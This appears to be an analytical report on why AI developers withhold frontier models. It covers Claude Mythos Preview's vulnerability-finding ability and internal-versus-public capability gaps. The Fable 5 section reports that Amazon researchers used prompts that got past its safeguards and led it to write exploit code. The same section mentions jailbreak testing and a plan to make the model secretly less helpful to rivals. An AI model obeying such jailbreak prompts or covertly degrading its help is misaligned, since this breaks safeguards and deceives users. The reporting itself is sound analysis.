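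Three accounts of what happened conflict. Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic had trained the model and found it better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have been given its size and cost. In December SemiAnalysis wrote that the model had performed well, and that Anthropic had used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet because this made more economic sense than selling the large model. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

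Amodei had direct knowledge, so the denial is strong evidence against the second half of SemiAnalysis's story. But Amodei dated the training to early 2024, and Anthropic released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October, so the denial may not cover the upgrade. The denial also leaves open how good Claude 3.5 Opus was. Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis agree that the model wasn't worth its price to customers, but that could be true of a strong model or a mediocre one.

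Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a clearer case. Meta announced the model, which had nearly two trillion weights, on 5 April 2025 while it was still in training. Meta claimed that it beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics benchmarks, and reported a score of 73.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Meta didn't mention Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model that Google had launched eleven days earlier with a score of 84% on the same test.

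Meta never released Behemoth. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the model from April to June and then to autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve it, and staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to justify a release. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training the model, that its internal results were poor, and that the company's new AI lab had discussed abandoning it.

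Behemoth shows that a developer can publish impressive scores for a disappointing model. Nobody outside Meta could run Behemoth, and Meta chose both the tests and the models to compare it with. A reader in April 2025 could have noticed the missing comparison, which was a better clue to the model's quality than any score Meta reported.

### A gold medal before a product

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model solved five of the six problems under the contestants' time limits and without tools, for 35 of 42 points. OpenAI said it wouldn't release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

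The evidence was much better than Meta's. OpenAI published the proofs, so any mathematician could read them, and the problems were only days old, which ruled out memorised solutions. Three former medallists had graded the work, though critics objected that OpenAI had recruited them itself. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, warned that results depend heavily on the conditions of the test, such as how many attempts a team makes before choosing one to submit.

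The result suggested a large gap between internal and public models. When the MathArena team gave the same problems to public models, the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. But some of that gap came from how people ran the models. Within days, two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five problems by making it check and revise its proofs many times, though they at first gave it hints on two of the problems.

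OpenAI's lead over its main rival was even smaller. Two days after the announcement, Google reported the same score for an advanced version of Gemini, and the Olympiad's own coordinators had marked its answers. Google gave that version to a small group of mathematicians in August and sold subscribers a faster one that reached only bronze level. In late November the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that also solved five of the six problems, although solutions were online by then. OpenAI had the strong model it claimed, but its announcement didn't show that it led the frontier.

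### What distinguished the strong models

| Model | Reason given | What outsiders could check at the time | Time to release | Verdict in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Misuse | Smaller versions; a paper with scores | 9 months | Strong, but much less dangerous than feared |
| LaMDA (2021) | Safety and accuracy | Recorded conversations; limited demonstrations from August 2022 | 22 months, in a lightweight version | Strong in 2021, behind by its release |
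| First Claude (2022) | None at first; later, safety research | Almost nothing | About a year | Strong, but weaker than GPT-4 |
| GPT-4 (2022) | None at first; later, safety testing | Almost nothing before February 2023 | 7 months | Strong, with a clear lead |
| Claude 3.5 Opus (2024) | None | Nothing | Never | Disputed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | Still in training | Scores that Meta selected | Never | Disappointing |
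| OpenAI's Olympiad model (2025) | Experimental | Complete proofs | 4 months until a public model matched it | Strong, but Google had an equal |

A developer's stated reason for withholding a model is a poor guide to the model's quality. OpenAI and Google both cited safety when they withheld strong models, but a developer with a weak model can cite it too. Solaiman and colleagues mention a student in Munich who planned to publish a replica of GPT-2 but decided against it after talking with researchers. The replica reportedly performed worse than the small version of GPT-2 that anyone could already download.

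Outsiders could judge a withheld model better when they had work they could examine. They could check the Olympiad proofs without having to trust OpenAI. For GPT-2, they could test the smaller versions and see in the paper how scores rose with size, which made the claims about the largest version easy to believe. For Behemoth, Meta provided only a table of scores.

A missed release date followed by silence should lower anyone's estimate of a model more than silence alone. Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth were the only two of the seven models that developers publicly promised and then failed to deliver. OpenAI told people from the start not to expect its Olympiad model soon, and it had announced no date for GPT-4. Two cases, one of them disputed, are too few to establish a rule, and developers also postpone good models.

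Most of the strong models also reached a few outsiders before release. OpenAI shared GPT-2 with research partners and GPT-4 with Bill Gates and Microsoft, and some companies were testing Claude by January 2023. There is no sign that Meta gave outsiders similar access to Behemoth.

None of these features shows how long a lead will last. Several groups had replicated GPT-2 within six months, and Google matched OpenAI's Olympiad score in two days. GPT-4, about which OpenAI had said almost nothing, kept its lead longest.

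### Models missing from the record

The count of five strong models out of seven probably overstates how often withheld models are strong. Outsiders learn about a withheld model if the developer announces it, somebody leaks its existence, or it eventually comes out. Strong models usually come out, but a developer that abandons a weak one has no reason to mention it. The public knows about Behemoth because Meta advertised it too early, and about Claude 3.5 Opus because Anthropic had promised it. OpenAI never announced Arrakis, a model it scrapped in 2023 after disappointing results, and outsiders know of it only because The Information reported on it.

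The distortion can be large. Suppose developers withhold ten strong models and ten weak ones, and the public eventually hears of nine of the strong ones but only three of the weak. Nine of the twelve known models, or 75%, would then be strong, compared with half of all the withheld models. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example suggests that someone who hears of a new withheld model should start by putting the chance that it is strong below five in seven.

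Some strong models are also missing from the public record. The groups that had privately replicated GPT-2 by August 2019 were working partly on proprietary systems, and OpenAI noted that it was often unclear whom to ask about them. A developer may also use a good model internally and replace it before anyone outside hears of it. If Anthropic had not written in a March 2023 essay that it held back the first Claude in 2022, people might have thought it trained the model in a hurry to respond to ChatGPT.

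## What did the withholding of Claude Mythos Preview show?

Outsiders could see very little of most models that developers held back before 2026, but they have much more evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but didn't sell it to the public. Partner companies used the model, government testers examined it, and nine weeks later Anthropic released a closely related model to everybody. We can therefore compare the explanations people gave for the delay with what happened afterwards.

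### From a leak to Project Glasswing

Anthropic's staff first used the model on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, according to the company's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, because it worried that the model might damage the company's systems.

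News of the model leaked in March, about two weeks before the announcement, according to VibecodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos*. The leak matters because it came before any official explanation. gentic.news reported that the leaked text described cost as an obstacle, and that the model had to become "much more efficient" before a wide release. The site is a weak source because it mistook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, for Anthropic's current one.

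In April Anthropic gave a different reason for withholding Mythos Preview. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting "zero-day" vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. This skill can help defenders repair software, but it can also help attackers break in. Anthropic wanted defenders to have the model first, so it offered access only through a programme named Project Glasswing.

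Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity and promised up to $100 million of free use.

Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The programs' maintainers had fixed both. For many other flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Once it publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them in April.

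Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview from most customers, though its safety policy didn't require it to. Under that policy, it assessed risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not from cyberattacks, and it judged that catastrophic risk remained low. Its own staff still benefited from the model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes heavy internal use for coding, generating data and other work.

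### The release and withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two versions: Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and Mythos 5, which went only to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, but their safeguards differ. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and pass risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so Opus 4.8 at first answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Even so, the classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

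Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. They found none, though the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short trial.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to switch off both models. On 12 June the US government used its export control powers to ban foreign nationals from using them, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

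The cause was a report from Amazon, an Anthropic investor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards with prompts that led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House.

Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by any frontier developer. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older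 model, could write the same exploit. If those results are right, Amazon's technique hadn't given access to the abilities that made the new model dangerous. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments Anthropic lists include giving government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the situation a "fragile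 truce".

Outsiders learned something from this about Anthropic's safeguards and the government's power over releases, but nothing about who had the best model. For 19 days, Anthropic's best public model was weaker than before, although the company's technology hadn't got worse. Anthropic probably still led the Artificial Analysis index during that time, because *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, puts Opus 4.8 second there, four points behind Fable 5.

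### Danger, chips, copying or publicity?

Anthropic's own explanation, the danger of cyberattacks, has good support. Opus 4.6, its best public model before Mythos Preview, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests. If the new model was much better at hacking, selling it with the same protections would have been reckless. Anthropic also said in advance that a wider release would require strong enough safeguards, which it would first test on a less dangerous Opus model. When Fable 5 came out with new safeguards in June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) mentioned that condition. The release was what Anthropic's explanation predicted, which makes that explanation more credible.

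The Financial Times, citing people with knowledge of the matter, reported a less flattering explanation: Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this. Lungo's *Release tension* sets out the case for a shortage. Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, which suggests that it needed far more computing power, and Anthropic was already limiting how much customers could use Claude at busy times. A closed programme let the company admit new customers when it had capacity for them.

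The leaked remark about efficiency fits this account. But neither the report nor the denial is easy to check, because the newspaper's sources are anonymous and a company that sells to businesses has an obvious reason not to admit that it can't meet demand.

TechCrunch suggested that Anthropic may have wanted to prevent distillation. Rivals would have struggled to buy the model's outputs secretly, because the model had only about fifty customers and Anthropic knew them all by name. The company had already caught large-scale attempts to distill Claude. Lungo adds a related commercial motive: withholding the best models shifts power from the makers of applications such as Cursor, a coding tool, to the developers whose models they use.

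Others saw the withholding as publicity. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, recalls the alarm in the press, the meetings in Washington and the jump in Anthropic's valuation that followed. Two months later, Marcus writes, Anthropic "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. Some outsiders had certainly exaggerated what the model could do. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours described "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", an ability no published test had shown.

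The business newsletter Stratechery moved towards Anthropic's account after trying Fable 5. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* begins with sympathy for the cynics, but reports that Fable 5 made GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 "feel small and dumb". Although this impression came from general use, not security tests, the article accepts that the model may be better at hacking and that the cautious release was justified. In Stratechery's view, Anthropic truly believes in the danger, and its precautions also tend to be good for its business.

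### A big step for Anthropic, a smaller one for the frontier

How impressive Mythos Preview looked depended on which models people compared it with. It was a large improvement over earlier Claude models. On the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index, it scored 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so it reached that score about five months earlier than the trend predicted.

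Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.9 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends almost entirely on a single model, Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, was only about one point above the old trend.

The analyst pointestimate objects in *How good is Mythos?* that the AECI trend includes only Anthropic's models. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the USAMO, an American mathematics competition, far above earlier Claude models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% in March. The jump on Anthropic's chart was therefore partly Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

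To correct for this, pointestimate used published scores to estimate where Mythos Preview would stand on Epoch's public index. The estimates were about 160 and 161.5, depending on the benchmarks used. They put the model one to two months ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, couldn't show whether Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It had estimated about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 6 to 98. The newer interval lies entirely within the older one, so the estimates are consistent with a large improvement or none. By April the best models had reached the limit of METR's tasks.

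AISI's tests are more directly relevant to the danger. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, which Anthropic says would take an expert more than ten hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, and it did so in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had completed 28 in its best attempt. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's harder network, Cooling Tower.

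The Last Ones was also easier than a real target because it had no active defenders or defensive software and didn't penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Within about four weeks of the announcement, a public model had roughly matched these results.

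| Test | Mythos Preview | OpenAI's public model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, completed attempts | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) |
| CyberGym, finding and reproducing software flaws | 83.1% | 81.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, varied computer tasks | 82% | 82.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| BrowseComp, finding obscure facts online | 86.9% | 90.1% (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

The difference on The Last Ones means very little. A model with a 20% success rate would still succeed in at least three of ten attempts about a third of the time. Combining the cyber tests, pointestimate put Mythos Preview ahead of the earlier trend by 0.75 months and GPT-5.5 ahead by 1.36 months. These estimates are rough, but even the top of the range for Mythos Preview was only 2.6 months. GPT-5.5 also cost about a quarter or a fifth as much per token, so it would probably do better on a fixed budget.

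Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in programming. It scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, about three months ahead of the trend. Its 93.9% on the older SWE-bench Verified is harder to believe. OpenAI had found 82 of that test's 500 problems so badly flawed that even a perfect programmer might fail them. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the flawed ones, perhaps because some of the solutions were in its training data. Anthropic maintained that memorisation wasn't the main reason for the improvement, but using its own detection method, it found more signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro than on the older test.

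These benchmark comparisons are artificial, and they leave out the real discoveries that caused most of the alarm. InfoQ reports that Mythos had found 23,019 issues by June, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity. That is a lot of useful work for defenders, but it doesn't show how much better the model was than its rivals, because there are no comparable results for them. One flaw had escaped earlier tools and human reviewers for 27 years, but GPT-5.5 might also have found it if somebody had run it on the same code with the same budget.

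Mythos Preview was therefore a strong model, and probably the best one for programming that outsiders knew about in April. The public evidence doesn't show that it had a long lead in hacking. This only partly weakens Anthropic's case for withholding it, because a model can be on trend and still be the first one that is dangerous to sell without safeguards.

### What later events can settle

Prices and access since April offer the best test of whether danger or computing power kept the model back.

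| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April | Opus 4.6 | $5 and $25 | Anyone |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | $25 and $125 | Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | $10 and $50 | Anyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 | Glasswing partners |
| November | Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | Anyone |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 and $40 | Vetted security and life science users |

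Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody but restricted Mythos 5, which is the same model at the same price but without the cyber safeguards. A shortage of chips can't explain that decision, but the danger of a model without those safeguards easily can. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same division for the next pair of models in September. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Mythos 5.2* show that it continued in November, when the price was less than a third of Mythos Preview's.

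Glasswing's terms are also better explained by the model's danger than by a shortage of computing power. Anthropic permitted only one kind of work and gave away much of the access. A company that only wanted to ration computing power would have sold access to whoever paid most, for any purpose.

However, the gift was small enough to be possible even during a shortage. At list prices, $100 million buys 800 billion output tokens or 4 trillion input tokens. Google's developer customers used about 300 trillion tokens in a month in late 2025, though mostly on much cheaper models.

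The limits Anthropic put on Fable 5 are also direct evidence that it was short of computing power. At launch, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had "sufficient capacity". After the withdrawal, subscribers could spend at most half of their weekly allowance on it, and only for another week. If Anthropic had trouble serving Fable 5 in June, serving a model that cost two and a half times as much would hardly have been easier in April. Amodei's denial could still be true in a narrow sense, if the company lacked the chips for a wide release but would have withheld the model anyway.

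The length of the delay doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that Amodei later put the delay at four months. That is roughly right counting from internal use in February, but only two months passed between the announcement and the release of Fable 5. In those two months Anthropic built new safeguards and a cheaper model. It also agreed that spring to rent SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* describes the theory that new computing deals made the June release possible. The dates are consistent with that theory, but they are equally consistent with Anthropic waiting until the safeguards were ready.

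Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards by moving staff from other teams, but only in the month before the launch. That timing is odd if safeguards were the only thing preventing a release in April, because the extra people didn't arrive until May. Anthropic may have needed time to learn what it had to block, or it may have seen little reason to hurry while it couldn't have served many customers.

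The fall in price is ambiguous too. Anthropic may have made the model cheaper to run, as the leaked text said it needed to, or it may have accepted a smaller profit because GPT-5.5 was so much cheaper. The high price in April could have reflected a high serving cost, or Anthropic could have charged more because its few customers were large and had no alternative.

Anthropic was clearly also worried about copying, since Fable 5's classifiers screen for distillation attempts. At launch it planned to make Fable 5 secretly less helpful to people building rival frontier models. Stratechery quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of use. Anthropic then dropped the secrecy and openly passed such requests to Opus 4.8. But it was willing to sell Fable 5's outputs to the public in June, with only classifiers and monitoring to stop copying. Distillation may have been an extra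 reason for caution in April, but there is no sign that it was the deciding one.

Publicity alone can't explain why Anthropic accepted drawbacks in June such as classifiers that annoyed customers and a rule that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days, but nobody can rule it out as an additional motive. The rise in Anthropic's valuation doesn't help decide whether it was one, since true warnings can be profitable too.

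Marcus's point that the world didn't end proves little either, because only selected partners had the model until June, and the public then got it with safeguards. GPT-5.5's public release is a better test because its cyber scores were very similar to Mythos Preview's, but Axios reports that OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted users.

Anthropic's caution gave defenders only a few weeks alone with the model before a rival offered similar abilities in GPT-5.5, and some surely needed longer than that to repair the flaws Mythos Preview had found. By mid-July the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also nearly caught up with Fable 5, though in general capability rather than hacking specifically.

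Danger and a shortage of computing power are therefore both credible explanations, and either could have prevented a wide release in April on its own. To find out which mattered more, outsiders would need to know when the safeguards were ready and how many spare chips Anthropic had that spring. If the safeguards were ready in May but Anthropic still delayed the release for lack of chips, the Financial Times' sources would be closer to the truth than Amodei.

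## How far ahead are the models kept inside?

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and ordinary customers first got a comparable model, Fable 5, on 9 June. For those 105 days the company had a large internal-public gap, the difference in capability between its best internal model and its best public one. Benchmark rankings cover only public models, so anyone who wants to know which developer has the best model must also estimate each developer's gap.

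### Points and months

Observers measure the gap in points on a capability index or in months of progress, and convert points to months by dividing them by the developer's pace. Suppose an internal model is five points better than the public one. If the developer gains 15 points a year, the gap is four months. If it gains 30 points a year, the gap is two months, even though its staff have the same advantage over its customers.

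If a developer always releases a model two months after its staff get it, faster progress widens the gap between its internal and public models in points but not in months. The gap is 2.5 points when models improve by 15 points a year, 5 points at 30 and 10 points at 60. Points are more useful for judging what staff can do that customers can't, and months for judging how soon a rival could catch up.

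### An average of five points at Anthropic

*If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI* (Brinton, November 2026) estimated the gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from a chart in METR's assessment of the company. The chart shows AECI scores for public models and for internal ones with names such as Model 2 and Model 4. Brinton compared the internal and public scores for each day from late February, when staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. An internal model counted from the date when most employees could use it. The average gap was about five points.

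Converting this into months requires knowing Anthropic's rate of progress. *dprkay's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous commenter (dprkay, 2026), puts the recent trend on the same chart at about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier pace, so the earlier pace was a little over 15 points a year.

| Gap | AECI points | Months at the earlier pace | Months at the recent pace |
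|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's average | 5 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| The same, counting Fable 5's withdrawal | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Model 2 and Model 3 Early, compared with public models of the same date | 1.6–1.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

The second row shows that a gap can widen without any change in technology. A government order made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 of the roughly 210 days in Brinton's period. To raise the average gap by 0.4 points, the withdrawal must have added about four points to the gap while it lasted.

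Brinton's average also depends heavily on Mythos Preview, which no publicly available model matched for about half of the period. The calculation starts just as staff got the model and the gap opened, so a longer period might have given a lower average.

The gap also varies in ways an average doesn't show. It jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the public gets one. The last row of the table comes from dprkay, who noticed that two internal models share dates with public ones and score only slightly higher. The difference is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The error margins on METR's chart are wide enough that the difference could also be noise.

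Brinton's figure is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's internal models were typically a few months ahead of its public ones in 2026, but it can't show how far ahead they are in December. Adding five points to Fable 5.2's score of 174 wouldn't give a valid estimate for Anthropic's best internal model, because the AECI and Epoch's public index aren't comparable and the data end about six weeks before Fable 5.2 came out.

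A gap in scores also leaves out how intensively people use the models. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power to run their models as the public does. This is a loose guess, but it supports the point that a developer could do much more than its customers even with the same model.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August 2026 risk report. According to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026), Model 2 scored 62.8% on CoBench, one of Anthropic's own tests, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The public had only Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards, although Gizchina calls Mythos 5 itself the company's top public model.

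The formula behind Epoch's index can roughly convert the 12.5-percentage-point gap into a difference in capability. Going from 50.3% to 62.8% raises the log-odds of success by 0.51, which is then divided by the benchmark's slope. CoBench's slope isn't public. If it were 0.08, like that of the machine-learning test WeirdML, Model 2 would be 6.4 index points better than Mythos 5, and if it were 0.21, like that of the puzzle test ARC-AGI, 2.4 points better. Anthropic described the improvement as a useful step, smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

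Model 2 on METR's chart is presumably the same model. If so, it leads a public model of the same date by less than two points on that chart, and that public model may have been better than Fable 5.

Anthropic withheld Model 2 because it hadn't finished its usual pre-release tests. The model had shown no new warning signs compared with Mythos 5. Some of the gap between a developer's internal and public models is the time such testing takes, so a developer that tests thoroughly will have a larger gap than a careless one with equally good models.

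### What anonymous sources add

Anonymous sources told Mills that Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models were "far more powerful" than their public ones, but the report gave no scores. It appeared on 24 November, two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the sources were presumably comparing the unreleased models with very recent ones.

The description may be consistent with Brinton's five-point gap. Five points on Epoch's index originally matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so if AECI points are about the same size, someone who used both models daily could fairly call the better one far more powerful. The sources may also be describing models that staff got after September. Proofs by unreleased models from both companies support the claim in mathematics, but those models could be much closer to the public ones in other fields.

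Mills also reports that people inside and outside the two companies are debating whether future frontier models should be kept for internal use only. Some insiders want to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Slower releases would tend to widen the gap between internal and public models, while delaying training could narrow it by holding back the internal model.

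OpenAI itself has provided some evidence, in a log-perplexity chart that included an unreleased model better than everything the company sold. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Sottiaux said on 5 September that before its general release, Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage", and that it had made the team productive enough to bring some plans forward by six months.

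That shows what a developer can gain from a gap, but it comes from an employee praising the company's new product. It also doesn't measure the gap, because a modest improvement in a model can save months if it makes one difficult job possible.

### Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers

Brinton's method requires dated scores for internal models, and METR's assessment provides them only for Anthropic. Mills' sources describe only Anthropic and OpenAI. The lack of evidence about other developers doesn't show that they have no gap, because journalists and evaluators have looked hardest at the two leading companies.

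Google released Gemini 4 Neon to subscribers three weeks after giving selected users the slightly weaker Gemini 4 Carbon. The delay between limited access and public release was therefore short, but these dates don't show when Google's own staff got either model.

Meta's best-documented case of withholding a model is Llama 4 Behemoth, which it held back in 2025 because the model was disappointing. A developer in that position may have almost no gap between its best internal model and its public one. Chinese developers that publish their models' weights can still have a gap, since the weights of one model reveal nothing about the next. SpaceXAI can have one too. Its sale of a whole data centre's capacity to Anthropic is stronger evidence about its spare chips than about its unreleased models.

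### The lull of August 2026

In August 2026, progress at the frontier seemed to slow. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation on 19 August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and can't overtake. Anthropic and OpenAI had both held back models, and OpenAI had said it was pausing development of its most advanced models while it investigated possible alignment problems.

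Siegler considered several explanations. Cynics thought the companies wanted to make it harder for competitors to follow them, or to limit their spending before going public. The companies might also have run out of computing power, or they might have disliked what they saw in their newest models and feared losing control of them.

Government vetting probably played only an indirect part. At the time, the White House merely planned to vet frontier models before wide release, and Siegler stressed that there was no formal agreement to slow down. But the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, so developers had good reason to be careful about releasing anything stronger. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an undated note in a Substack newsletter, says that the government also restricted the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

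OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before releasing it, which suggests that safety was at least part of the reason for withholding the model. A shortage of chips could also have contributed.

The lull also affected releases much more than the models staff could use. Anthropic's employees were already using Model 2, and Astra was speeding up work at OpenAI before customers could have it. The gap between internal and public models was widening at both companies that month, but someone who tracked only public models would have concluded that progress had stalled.

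### Will the gap widen?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and released models to widen. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the downsides of releasing a model will grow for the leading developer while the benefits shrink.

A fixed delay becomes a bigger difference in capability when progress speeds up, and Patel expects the delay to grow too. Before a release, a developer has to build classifiers and user interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud partners, and deal with legal questions and publicity. It also has to train the model for work its own researchers don't need, such as making slides and animated videos. All of this takes effort away from research, and as AI speeds up that research, the same amount of effort means more lost progress.

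Releasing models may also become politically riskier. Patel thinks AI is a year or two from completely automating some office jobs. If each new model then threatens another group of workers, developers may worry that releasing it will provoke the public or the government, whereas internal research attracts much less attention. A developer that expects to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field, would also expect it to be worth far more than extra sales of its current models.

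This is a good account of the incentives, but it underestimates how much developers need revenue to keep doing research. Anthropic needs rapid sales growth to pay for the $895 billion it has promised to spend, and its business customers can easily switch to a rival. A developer that keeps its best models internal too long could lose the income that pays for its chips.

Competition doesn't force a developer to sell its best model, though. To keep customers, it only needs a public model that matches its rivals' public models. If Anthropic and OpenAI both kept a strong model internal, neither would lose sales to the other, and the gap between internal and public models could grow at both companies. How far it could grow would then depend on how close the next developer willing to release was. With a rival as close as the Chinese model Kimi K3 was in July 2026, a leader that stopped updating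 its public model would fall behind within months.

Leaks and staff who want credit are weaker constraints. News of Mythos Preview leaked before its announcement, and Sottiaux's remark about Astra shows how willing employees are to talk about an advantage once it's safe. Outsiders learn from these disclosures that a gap exists, but the gap remains until somebody can use a comparable model. Researchers who change employers may do more to close gaps in the long run, because they bring methods that help rivals build and release similar models.

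So far, the dates don't clearly support either side. dprkay suspects that Model 4, which staff got in late September, belongs to the Mythos family. If Model 4 became Fable 5.2, the public waited about six weeks for it, less than half the wait for a model that matched Mythos Preview. That would count against Patel's forecast, but the identification is a guess, and two releases are too few to show a trend.

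### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in 2025. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to keep models that can speed up AI research internal. The abstract reports that 17 of all 25 expected developers or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research capabilities for internal use. Both figures can be right, because a researcher can expect more secrecy in general without expecting that a particular kind of model will never be released. Claude, an AI model, sorted the interviews into the categories behind the lower figure, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

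Those who expected public release gave reasons that Patel's argument leaves out. In four interviews, researchers pointed out that outside customers can create value that the developer can't. One researcher from a frontier developer thought AI companies had "vast incentives" to trade with other industries because they know so little outside AI. In three interviews, researchers questioned whether a developer could keep an advantage secret, given espionage, staff moving between companies and rivals making the same discoveries. Several researchers also expected company culture to matter and contrasted Meta's openness with OpenAI's secrecy.

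In seven interviews, researchers cited government action as a reason for public deployment, because they expected officials to stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. One predicted an FBI raid. In 2026 the US government instead made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that well-meant delays like this may do harm by widening the gap between internal and public models, and tentatively recommends against them unless work inside the companies slows down too.

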